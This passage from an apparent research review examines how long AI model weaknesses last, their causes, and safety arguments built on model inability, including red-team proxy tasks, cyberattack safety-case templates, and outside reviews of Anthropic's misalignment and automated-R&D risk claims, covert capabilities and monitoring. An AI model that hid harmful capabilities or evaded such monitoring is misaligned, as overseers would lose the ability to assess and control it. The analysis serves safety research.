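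A high rate of guessing, by contrast, is not a fixed property of language models at any particular size. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 81% of the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% correctly but guessed wrongly on 26% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, that is about 49 false answers from GPT-5 and 22 from Claude Haiku 4.5. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, found that two of three frontier models still guessed at almost every question they couldn't answer, while Jais 3 models of every size usually admitted that they didn't know. These are one-time results from different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

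The best evidence over time concerns software packages, ready-made code that programmers download by name from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and put malicious code behind it. In a 2024 study, researchers gave programming questions to 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini.

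The weakness hardly changed in commercial models over about two years. Open-weight models did improve, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the new test. Churilov also checked names more carefully than the original researchers had, which lowered his own earlier figures by about a fifth. Part of that correction would probably apply to the 2024 rates too, making progress look even smaller. However, he ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal effort and the Claude models without extended thinking, so newer models might do better with more test-time compute. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so changing suppliers wouldn't reliably help.

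### Security flaws in code that works

A program can do everything its user asked for and still be open to attack. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened across three successive releases from seven developers. Each of the 32 models wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 small tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on input an attacker might use. The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that passed the first set and failed the second.

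The table shows how far the gap moved from its level in each developer's first release, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Developer | Releases compared | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M2.5, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3, Qwen 3 Coder, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0 |
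| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 4.7, GLM 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7 |

Every developer's gap has narrowed, though Google's change could be chance, and no developer has eliminated the gap. In the newest releases, it ranges from 13% of programs for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's models improved even though their gap stayed nearly flat, much as models improved during the flat stretch in METR's approval rates. Between Google's first and third releases, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%.

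Some flaws were far more persistent than average. One is log injection, in which a program copies a user's text into its records without removing line breaks, which lets the user forge entries. Nearly all working programs had this flaw on tasks where it could occur, regardless of developer, model size or release. A similar flaw in web headers was almost as persistent. GPT-5 avoided it more than half the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. Other flaws declined and then came back. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow, an arithmetic error, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models.

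The prompts never asked for secure code, so these results describe what models do by default. The results also depend on the tools a model uses. When a task required checking a digital signature, 73% of working programs in the language Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The usual Python library requires the programmer to specify the method of checking, so models that use it almost always get this right. A library's maintainers could therefore remove a weakness without anyone training a new model.

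### Weaknesses that disappeared

Other weaknesses disappeared quickly. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report and the program it concerns, and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from the low single digits to saturation, meaning close to 100%, in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Models also used to fail at long tasks. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

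Leaked questions inflated some SWE-bench scores, and METR's reviews showed that maintainers would often reject fixes that pass the tests. Even so, models have improved enough to seriously weaken any safety argument that assumed they could not repair unfamiliar software.

Before 2025, one of the most widely cited reasoning failures was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples, so memorised answers are of little use. People find the puzzles easy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems stayed below 20% for five years, until the winning entry in a 2024 competition scored 55.5%. The organisers then moved to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%.

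Competition systems now solve most of that set too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on December 4, 2026 was 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. These systems have to run offline on limited hardware, so the gain did not come from renting a bigger model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open-weight model on four graphics processors. Several agents wrote and tested small programs to solve each puzzle, and another step revised the results. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many such choices, none of which was enough alone.

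A third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts an agent into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first, but much of the weakness came from the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and condensed long histories. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

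Tests of its successor confirmed how much this mattered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A safety argument that relied on models failing at unfamiliar interactive problems would have been sound for about six months, or less if a user had improved the harness.

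### Whether lasting weaknesses are the hard ones to check

Designers of safety arguments want to predict which weaknesses will last. One proposal is that weaknesses last where software can't check whether a model has succeeded, as Kapoor and colleagues' growing chasm would suggest, but the records only partly support it.

| Weakness | Trend | Can software check success? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor structure in programs that agents build alone | Unstable, no steady improvement | Only partly |
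| Hard visual questions | 8–31% of records stay low, depending on the definition | Yes |
| Recall of rare facts at a fixed model size | No clear change | Yes |
| Invented packages, best model | 3.6% in 2024, 3.6% in 2026 | Yes |
| Working but insecure code | Smaller gap, still 13–28% | Yes |
| Fixing reported bugs (SWE-bench) | Nearly zero to saturation in two years | Yes |
| Reproducing papers (CORE-Bench) | 20% to saturation in fifteen months | Yes |
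| Novel puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 24% to 91% in one year | Yes |
| Open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic | 26% to 76% in six months | No |

Package names are the clearest counterexample, because a program can look one up in a registry in under a second. Log injection is nearly as clear, since an automatic test catches it every time it runs the attack. Conversely, success on Anthropic's open-ended coding tasks rose quickly without any such test.

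The three benchmarks on which the weakness vanished all have automatic checks. But researchers can run a test on dozens of models over several years only if scoring takes little effort, so the record contains few weaknesses that can't be checked automatically. A weakness that takes expert judgement to detect could have disappeared without anyone recording the trend.

Competition may explain the pattern better than checkability does. SWE-bench and ARC-AGI had public leaderboards, and ARC-AGI also had large prizes. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that the rankings people use to choose coding models seldom include security. If that is why log injection has lasted, the weakness could disappear soon after a popular leaderboard starts to count it. This would not apply to rare facts, because a developer has to provide the storage or connect a search tool.

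### How a weakness gets onto the list

People usually compile lists of weaknesses from whatever current models fail at. The organisers of the ARC-AGI series do this deliberately, making a new version as models catch up. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The claim that AI systems fail at ARC-AGI was true for most of the period from 2019 to early 2026, but it referred to three different tests over that time.

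A broad label can have the same effect. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists hallucination among the limitations that recur across generations, but reports lower rates for GPT-5. Hallucination would stay on the list whether the rate was 40% or 4%, and a safety argument might depend on the difference. Other entries, such as a lack of transparency and dependence on vendors' interfaces, don't concern the models' abilities.

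Hindsight adds a bias in the opposite direction. A list of weaknesses that have lasted three generations leaves out those that ended, so it makes weaknesses in general look durable. Choosing the tests first and then seeing which weaknesses last is more informative. This was done with the package questions and with the Inverse Scaling Prize, where most of the downward trends soon reversed.

If a weakness has lasted so far, that is still evidence that it will keep lasting. Suppose models have 100 weaknesses, of which 80 are fragile, with a 50% chance of surviving each new generation, and 20 are durable, with a 95% chance (all invented numbers). At the start, a weakness picked at random has a 59% chance of surviving the next generation. After three generations, about 10 fragile and 17 durable ones remain, and one picked at random from these has a 78% chance of surviving the next. A developer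 whose safeguard depended on that weakness would still have about a one in five chance of losing the safeguard in the next generation.

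## Why a weakness persists: proofs, architecture, training and elicitation

The number of model generations a weakness has survived gives only a rough idea of how long it will last, and its cause is a better guide. A weakness can persist because better performance is mathematically impossible, because the model's architecture (the fixed layout of its computation) hinders it, because training never rewarded the missing skill, or because nobody has used the model well enough to bring the skill out.

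### Theorems about unavoidable errors

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proved that every computable language model will hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Mohsin and colleagues prove a version of this in a few lines. They list all the models in some family and all possible questions, then construct an answer key that disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models, it could look like this:

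| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | No |
| Answer key | No | No | Yes |

The proof assumes that a computer program could list the models, and that the answer key can be a function that none of them computes. Under these assumptions, every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong, however long the list is.

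That second assumption is strong. The theorem shows that some answer key would make every listed model wrong on at least one question, but not that real-world facts form such a key. If the truth matched Model 2's answers, Model 2 would make no mistakes. The constructed key is also computable, so a program outside the list could answer everything correctly. Mohsin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every model will always hallucinate on some questions.

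This objection doesn't apply to the result on the halting problem, because the right answers are fixed in advance. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. A model that always answers yes or no to such questions must therefore be wrong on infinitely many of them.

But infinitely many errors can be rare. Suppose a model answers every question of up to a million characters correctly and every longer one wrongly. It makes infinitely many errors, but if only one question in a billion is longer than that, users will hardly ever see an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as we like, even where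 the inevitability theorems hold. They conclude that the hallucinations people see in practice come from the data or the algorithm.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies that this works only if the training data represent the questions that users will ask. In a changing world, no amount of past data can guarantee correct answers about the future. Suzuki and colleagues exclude that case, and their theorem doesn't show that collecting the necessary data is feasible. So we can expect some hallucination to continue, but we can't use the inevitability theorems to predict how much, or on which questions.

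### A ceiling on reliability

Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) ÷ *H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone sees the prompt, measured in bits, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the part of it that the prompt removes. The theorem is that no model's output can carry a larger share of the information about the right answer than this. It assumes that the model sees only the prompt and that its random choices contain no hidden information about the answer.

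Suppose a program must write out dates in words, and it receives only "03/04" and "05/06", equally often. Nine users in ten put the month first, and the rest put the day first. The right answer is then March 4 or May 6 with a probability of 45% each, and April 3 or June 5 with 5% each, which amounts to 1.47 bits of uncertainty. The prompt removes exactly one bit by showing which pair of numbers the user wrote, so the ceiling is 1 ÷ 1.47, or about 0.68.

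A model can still be right more than 68% of the time, since one that always assumes the month comes first will be right 90% of the time. If the form asked users which order they use, the remaining 0.47 bits of uncertainty would disappear and the ceiling would rise to 1, with no change to the model. If the program showed both readings and let the user choose, one of them would always be right.

These theorems limit how close a model can come to being right every time, but many uses require only one success. A model that succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, if the attempts are independent. The user benefits only if they can recognise the success and tolerate the failures. Similarly, a model that fails on most problems can still be useful for the few it solves. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions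 to 372 major open problems in mathematics in October 2026, although its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. That would be a very low score on a reliability test, but the solutions included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

Majumdar also derives a limit for long outputs, which looks more useful for safety. If each step has a probability of at least *ε* of an error that ruins the output, the chance that an output of *L* steps is acceptable is at most *e*^(−*εL*). With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this limit is 37% for 1,000 steps and 0.005% for 10,000.

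However, this result assumes that later steps never repair an earlier error, and coding agents routinely run tests and fix what fails. Majumdar shows that a checker that corrects errors along the way slows the decline. He expects checking to work better for code than for poetry, because most errors in code show up near where they occur. A bad division of a program into functions is an exception, since it may cause no trouble until several steps later.

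### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Within each layer, a transformer can process all the input tokens at the same time. This design makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text, but it limits how long a calculation can be when each step depends on the one before.

Suppose five cups each hide a different ball, and a list of 1,000 shuffles rearranges them. A person would find where the balls end up by going through the list in order. A network could save time by combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. That takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the network's number of layers stays the same.

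Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this intuition in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a threshold circuit whose depth does not grow with the input's length can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Real models meet this assumption because their precision is fixed.

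The theorem has two caveats. First, it concerns exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't rule out success on the lengths that people use. A model with 100 layers has more than enough depth for the 20 rounds that a million shuffles require, though training may not teach it to use its layers for this. Second, as of August 2026, nobody had proved that shallow circuits can't solve the cups problem, although most experts believe they can't. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey from that month, lists as open even the question of whether such circuits can solve every problem in P. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

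Widely held conjectures of this kind can turn out to be false. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. That hypothesis concerned how quickly the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow with their size. The limit on transformers rests on a different conjecture, but many other claims that a problem is hard depended on this one.

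### How written steps lift the limit

When a model writes out its reasoning, it reads each new token back in and runs through all its layers again. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2022 that their proof doesn't cover this. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

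| Written steps | Steps if *n* is 1,000 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| About log *n* | About 10 | Little or nothing new |
| About *n* | About 1,000 | Tracking a changing state, as in the cups problem |
| About *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Finding whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Varies | Every problem in P, and no others |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a simple computer. Each token it writes records one operation, and it uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, to find what it last stored in a given place. The proof requires an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. It shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also think that running a large model for the longest of these calculations would probably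 be impractical.

Experiments suggest that training can find suitable parameters for small problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on tasks that included combining shuffles, squaring a number repeatedly and computing a circuit's output. Models that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers, while those that didn't needed a great many or failed completely. They also proved that a transformer that writes *T* steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can.

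So a weakness that comes from the one-pass limit could survive years of growth in parameters and training data, then disappear when a developer lets the model think before answering. Tools can have the same effect. A model that can run code could solve the cups problem with a few lines of Python, and one that can save notes doesn't have to keep everything in its input. In either case, the theorem would still be true but would no longer describe the system people were using.

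The one-pass limit still applies where a model has to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The vision-language models with high error floors answered this way, replying with a single letter. A safety design could therefore rely on the limit only if the developer controlled how much the model writes and which tools it can use, and if the relevant problems were long enough for the limit to matter.

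### Skills that training does not reward

A likely explanation for why models build badly organised programs is that training does not reward them for doing better. No theorem explains the weakness. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and behaviour that earns a high score becomes more likely. For programs, the score usually depends on automatic tests. A bug can reduce the score to zero, while a redundant check or a 200-line function lowers it little or not at all. If the task ends when the tests pass, the model never has to extend a program that it organised badly.

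This missing-incentive hypothesis predicts that models can already write better-organised code than they usually do. A prompt that asked for cleaner code lowered erosion, so the prediction holds by at least one measure. The hypothesis also helps explain why erosion in OpenAI's models rose again after GPT 5.5. A change in training or in the default instructions could explain why newer and generally more capable models did worse, but a fixed limit on what models can do would not.

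Other evidence is harder to interpret. Even when the prompt asked for clean code, most programs got worse as the agents extended them. The models may have had no practice at maintaining their own code, or they may be bad at anticipating what a program will need later. Changing the prompt can't tell us which explanation is right.

A training experiment could test whether models' programs decay over successive extensions mainly because training doesn't reward making them easy to extend. A developer would train two copies of the same model, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other also for how easily a fresh agent can extend its programs over several further tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy's programs should decay more slowly, including on unfamiliar kinds of project, even though the model is no larger. If they decayed just as fast after plenty of such training, the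 missing reward would not be the main cause.

Rewarding a model for a lower erosion score might only teach it to write short functions, and the score barely predicts whether the next step will succeed. The method Patel and colleagues used to compare human and agent code is a better starting point for a reward, because it measures whether an agent can complete another task on top of the existing program. Scoring this way would be slower and noisier than running tests once, since each program would need several follow-up tasks.

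Developers now have a commercial reason to improve the design of their models' code, because Senior SWE-Bench ranks them partly on it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores have both risen. We would expect this if developers had begun to reward good design, but it doesn't prove that they have, because each release changes many things at once.

A weakness with this cause can last for many generations and then disappear in a single release, once a developer changes the reward. A cluttered coding style could take longer to remove, because newer models learn partly from code that earlier models wrote, which may make the style more common in the training data.

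A weakness can also come back when developers train for something else. In Majumdar's account, fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) shifts some of the model's limited capacity to that task. The loss on another task is proportional to √(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* measures how similar the two tasks are in structure, from 0 to 1. At *ρ* = 0.9, the loss is still 44% of what it would be for completely dissimilar tasks. The formula depends on simplifying assumptions, but it gives one possible reason why some security flaws declined in one release and reappeared in the next.

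### Abilities that nobody has brought out

Sometimes a model has an ability that the test doesn't show. Li and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved a model's reasoning. Worked examples helped even when the reasoning in them was wrong, so the improvement can't have come only from information in the examples. Li and colleagues argue that the model improved because it could write intermediate steps. If so, the prompt lifted the one-pass limit, which had lasted only because nobody had asked the model to write more.

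A prompt can also remove a weakness by asking for shorter answers, as Hakim's word limits did. Harnesses and effort settings can matter just as much. A harness that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning brought it close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and a higher effort setting reduced the erosion in Opus 5.5's programs. The model's parameters stayed the same in all these cases.

Poor elicitation is the least durable cause because any user who finds a better way to use the model can overcome the weakness, without waiting for a new release or telling the developer. Poor elicitation is also difficult to rule out because, although one success proves that a model has an ability, a failure shows only that one approach did not work. Suppose one prompt in 50 would bring out an ability. A tester who tries 20 prompts at random has about a 67% chance of missing it, while users who try 500 will almost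 certainly find it. Skilled testers don't choose prompts at random, but a popular model has far more users than testers.

### Telling the causes apart

To find the cause of a particular weakness, a tester can change one thing at a time and see what makes the weakness disappear.

| Cause | What would end the weakness | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical limit | Missing information, or a use that tolerates errors | Experts who see only the same prompt also disagree or fail |
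| Architecture | Written steps, tools, memory or a new design | Without written steps, accuracy falls as problems get longer, and models with more layers hold out longer |
| Training target | A reward for the missing skill | Training on the skill helps, though the model is no larger |
| Poor elicitation | A better prompt, harness or effort setting | The same model succeeds when somebody uses it differently |

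It makes sense to start by varying prompts, harnesses and effort settings, because these tests are easy to run and users will try the same things. If written reasoning removes the weakness, the tester can vary the length of the problem. An architectural limit should hardly matter on short problems and matter more on long ones. If the model fails equally often at every length and recovers when the tester rewords the question, the original prompt probably caused the failures.

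If nothing of this kind helps, the tester should next give the same prompts to human experts. If the experts agree on the answers and the model is wrong, missing information can't explain its errors. If the experts disagree, the tester should find out what else they would need to know and add it to the prompt. This would be worth doing with the visual questions that models of every size got wrong, since it would also expose errors in the answer key.

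Fine-tuning comes last because it costs the most. The amount needed to fix a weakness helps identify its cause. If a handful of examples is enough, the model probably had the skill already and the problem was elicitation. If it takes extensive fine-tuning, training had neglected the skill. Some weaknesses, such as poor recall of rare facts, remain even then. Mohsin and colleagues prove that no model of finite size can store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, though a larger model can store more.

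A weakness can have several causes at once. Elicitation explains part of why agents write poorly structured code. The decline that remains as they extend their programs could come from the missing incentive or from a deeper difficulty with planning ahead. A developer who wants to rely on that decline would need to run the training experiment to find out which, but if the experiment succeeded, it would also produce a model without the weakness.

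## Whether the weakness blocks the harm: safety arguments built on inability

Knowing why a weakness persists helps predict how long it will last, but not whether it will prevent a given harm, because the harm may not require the missing ability. An inability argument has to show that it does. Clymer and colleagues set out a very strong version, in which the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if somebody ran it on unmonitored servers with large amounts of computing power.

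### Six premises

The argument starts with a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm as an attacker would. A developer who wants to show that its model could not supply the software for a large fraud would have to establish six premises:

1. The red team has identified strategies by which users, or the model itself, could carry out the fraud if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
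3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has for these tasks.
5. The model will go on failing throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the model.

The developer has to justify the fine-tuning separately because a failure after poor fine-tuning proves little. Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of people doing the task, the best method. If the model still fails afterwards, it probably can't do the task, at least in the way the people did. But if the people in every example built one large program, the failure is weak evidence about whether the model could get the same result from several small ones.

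Clymer and colleagues expect the premise about the red team's skill to be hard to justify. Users can combine a model with other software, and no red team is likely to find the best combination. A developer could argue that improvements in such software will be too small to matter, or could monitor them and reassess the model. The claim that improvements will be small looks doubtful after ARC-AGI-3, where a better harness greatly raised the same models' scores.

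### A template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show what an inability argument could look like for cyberattacks. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason to say that a system won't do something. Their template connects a broad claim about safety to specific test results.

| Stage | What the developer supplies | Example |
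|---|---|---|
| Objective | The claim to establish | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Risk model | An attacker, a way of doing harm and a target | With the model's help, a non-expert finds and exploits software flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could |
| Proxy tasks | Exercises that stand in for the real skill | Capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text |
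| Evaluation | Results from one or more test set-ups | The model scored no higher than apprentices on finding flaws |

The claim is about how much the model helps an attacker, so it can hold even for a useful model. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises alone and apprentices solve 40% (invented figures). If non-experts solve 25% with the model's help, the claim holds, even though their score more than doubled. If they solve 45%, more than the apprentices, the claim fails.

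To get from the test to the claim, a developer has to make what Goemans and colleagues call a substitution, replacing the statement that the model is bad at finding flaws with the statement that it fails a set of flaw-finding exercises. This is valid only if the exercises and test conditions resemble real attacks. The template requires the developer to state that assumption and support it, for example with expert opinion or results from human participants. It also has a place for "defeaters", which are specific reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

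Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the attacks that need the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with these, they reason, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder cases. This inference works better for people than for language models, whose abilities are less even. GPT-4, for example, did well on several Inverse Scaling Prize tasks but failed Memo Trap. A model could fail a step that beginners find easy and succeed at one they find hard, so developers should include some hard tests too.

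Nobody can write exercises in advance for kinds of attack that don't yet exist, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and evidence that the developer would respond effectively. This part of the argument depends on the developer being able to act in time, and Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively withdraw an open-source model once people have copied it. A safety case for such a model therefore needs more foresight.

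### How later work changed the scheme

The template is for a safety case that a developer completes before release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a case that developers, regulators and auditors keep updating, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. It also accounts for suppliers that change a model without notice after another organisation has built a product on it.

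The same work includes arguments that compare a new system with an existing one, on the grounds that testers often have no agreed right answer to measure against. A claim that a system is "no worse than baseline" doesn't depend on the system lacking any ability. If criminals already have a tool that finds software flaws, a new model with the same skill might pass the comparison despite failing an inability test. Barrett and colleagues' trial safety case for robot software relied mainly on controls and used inability only as supporting evidence.

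Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to check safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more concrete evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Her criticism applies strongly to a claim that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, and less to the bottom level of the cyber template, where a claim names a test and a score the model must stay below.

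### Reliance on inability in current practice

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied, explicitly or implicitly, on their models' inability to cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still uses inability as one part of its argument about misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others concern how the models behave and whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent harm. Anthropic lists as limitations that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

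*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment written for METR and published in October, examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

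Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

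If the reviewers are right, this safety case would lose its main support once the models became capable enough, even though it has several layers. It would then rely on the remaining layers more than the evidence for them justifies. In March 2026, OpenAI likewise called models' limited control over their written reasoning reassuring, but said it did not know whether this limitation would last.

Evidence of inability has also become harder to obtain. One example concerns the risk that AI systems could take over research and development in some field and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models in a February 2026 report. METR (2026) agreed in May, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used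 the model, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in key fields, showed that the model couldn't do so.

The lack of public reports becomes better evidence the longer people use a model, but a developer deciding whether to release one doesn't have that evidence yet. The developer has to rely on tests, and as models improve, these are becoming less able to show the limits of their abilities. METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several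 weeks. It based this partly on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, but also on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with less conviction. A test that models have mastered can't support an inability argument, so the developer has to build harder tests or rely on judgement, and judgements can differ. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kinniment,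 Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), from the same month, concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Poor code structure as a safeguard

The way models organise programs could seem a good basis for an inability argument, because agents that build programs alone have improved unevenly at it. The argument would be that some harms require a large program that somebody keeps changing for months, and that a model working alone can't keep such a program in order. The program would become too difficult to change, so the model couldn't sustain the project or cause the harm.

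The inference from disorder to failure is weak, regardless of what the harm requires. Erosion hardly predicted whether an agent would pass the tests at the next step. Patel and colleagues found a clearer effect when agents built on agent-written code, but even the model with the largest drop lost less than a third of its output. A business would notice that loss, but it wouldn't stop a project that could tolerate delays.

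Those experiments also stop after eight steps at most, so disorder might still become crippling after 50, but a developer would have to test that before relying on it. A high erosion score describes the code and doesn't show that the model failed to do anything, so it is not failure at a proxy task in Clymer and colleagues' terms. A suitable proxy task would require the model to keep a program of the necessary size working through months of changes, with the best available prompts and tools.

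### Whether the harm needs long-lived code

Many harmful uses of software need a program to work only once or briefly. In the cyber template's main example, the attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, and neither step requires code that stays easy to change. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Its examples included finding vulnerabilities, which the agents could do despite the poor structure of their code.

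Other harms do require upkeep. A year-long fraud needs its software updated whenever the services it depends on change. Automated AI research needs large programs for training and testing models, and researchers alter these programs constantly. In such cases the weakness could at least slow a model working alone.

A harm may not require the model to work alone. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR objected that the argument overlooked how AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that this speedup could also contribute to the risk. The same objection applies to code, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code while engineers direct and review the work. If the danger comes from faster research, it doesn't matter whether Claude could maintain that code without them.

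### Rewriting the program instead of maintaining it

A model could also avoid maintaining a program by writing a new one whenever the requirements change. The first version a model writes is usually better organised than one it has extended several times, so each rewrite would remove some of the disorder that those extensions added.

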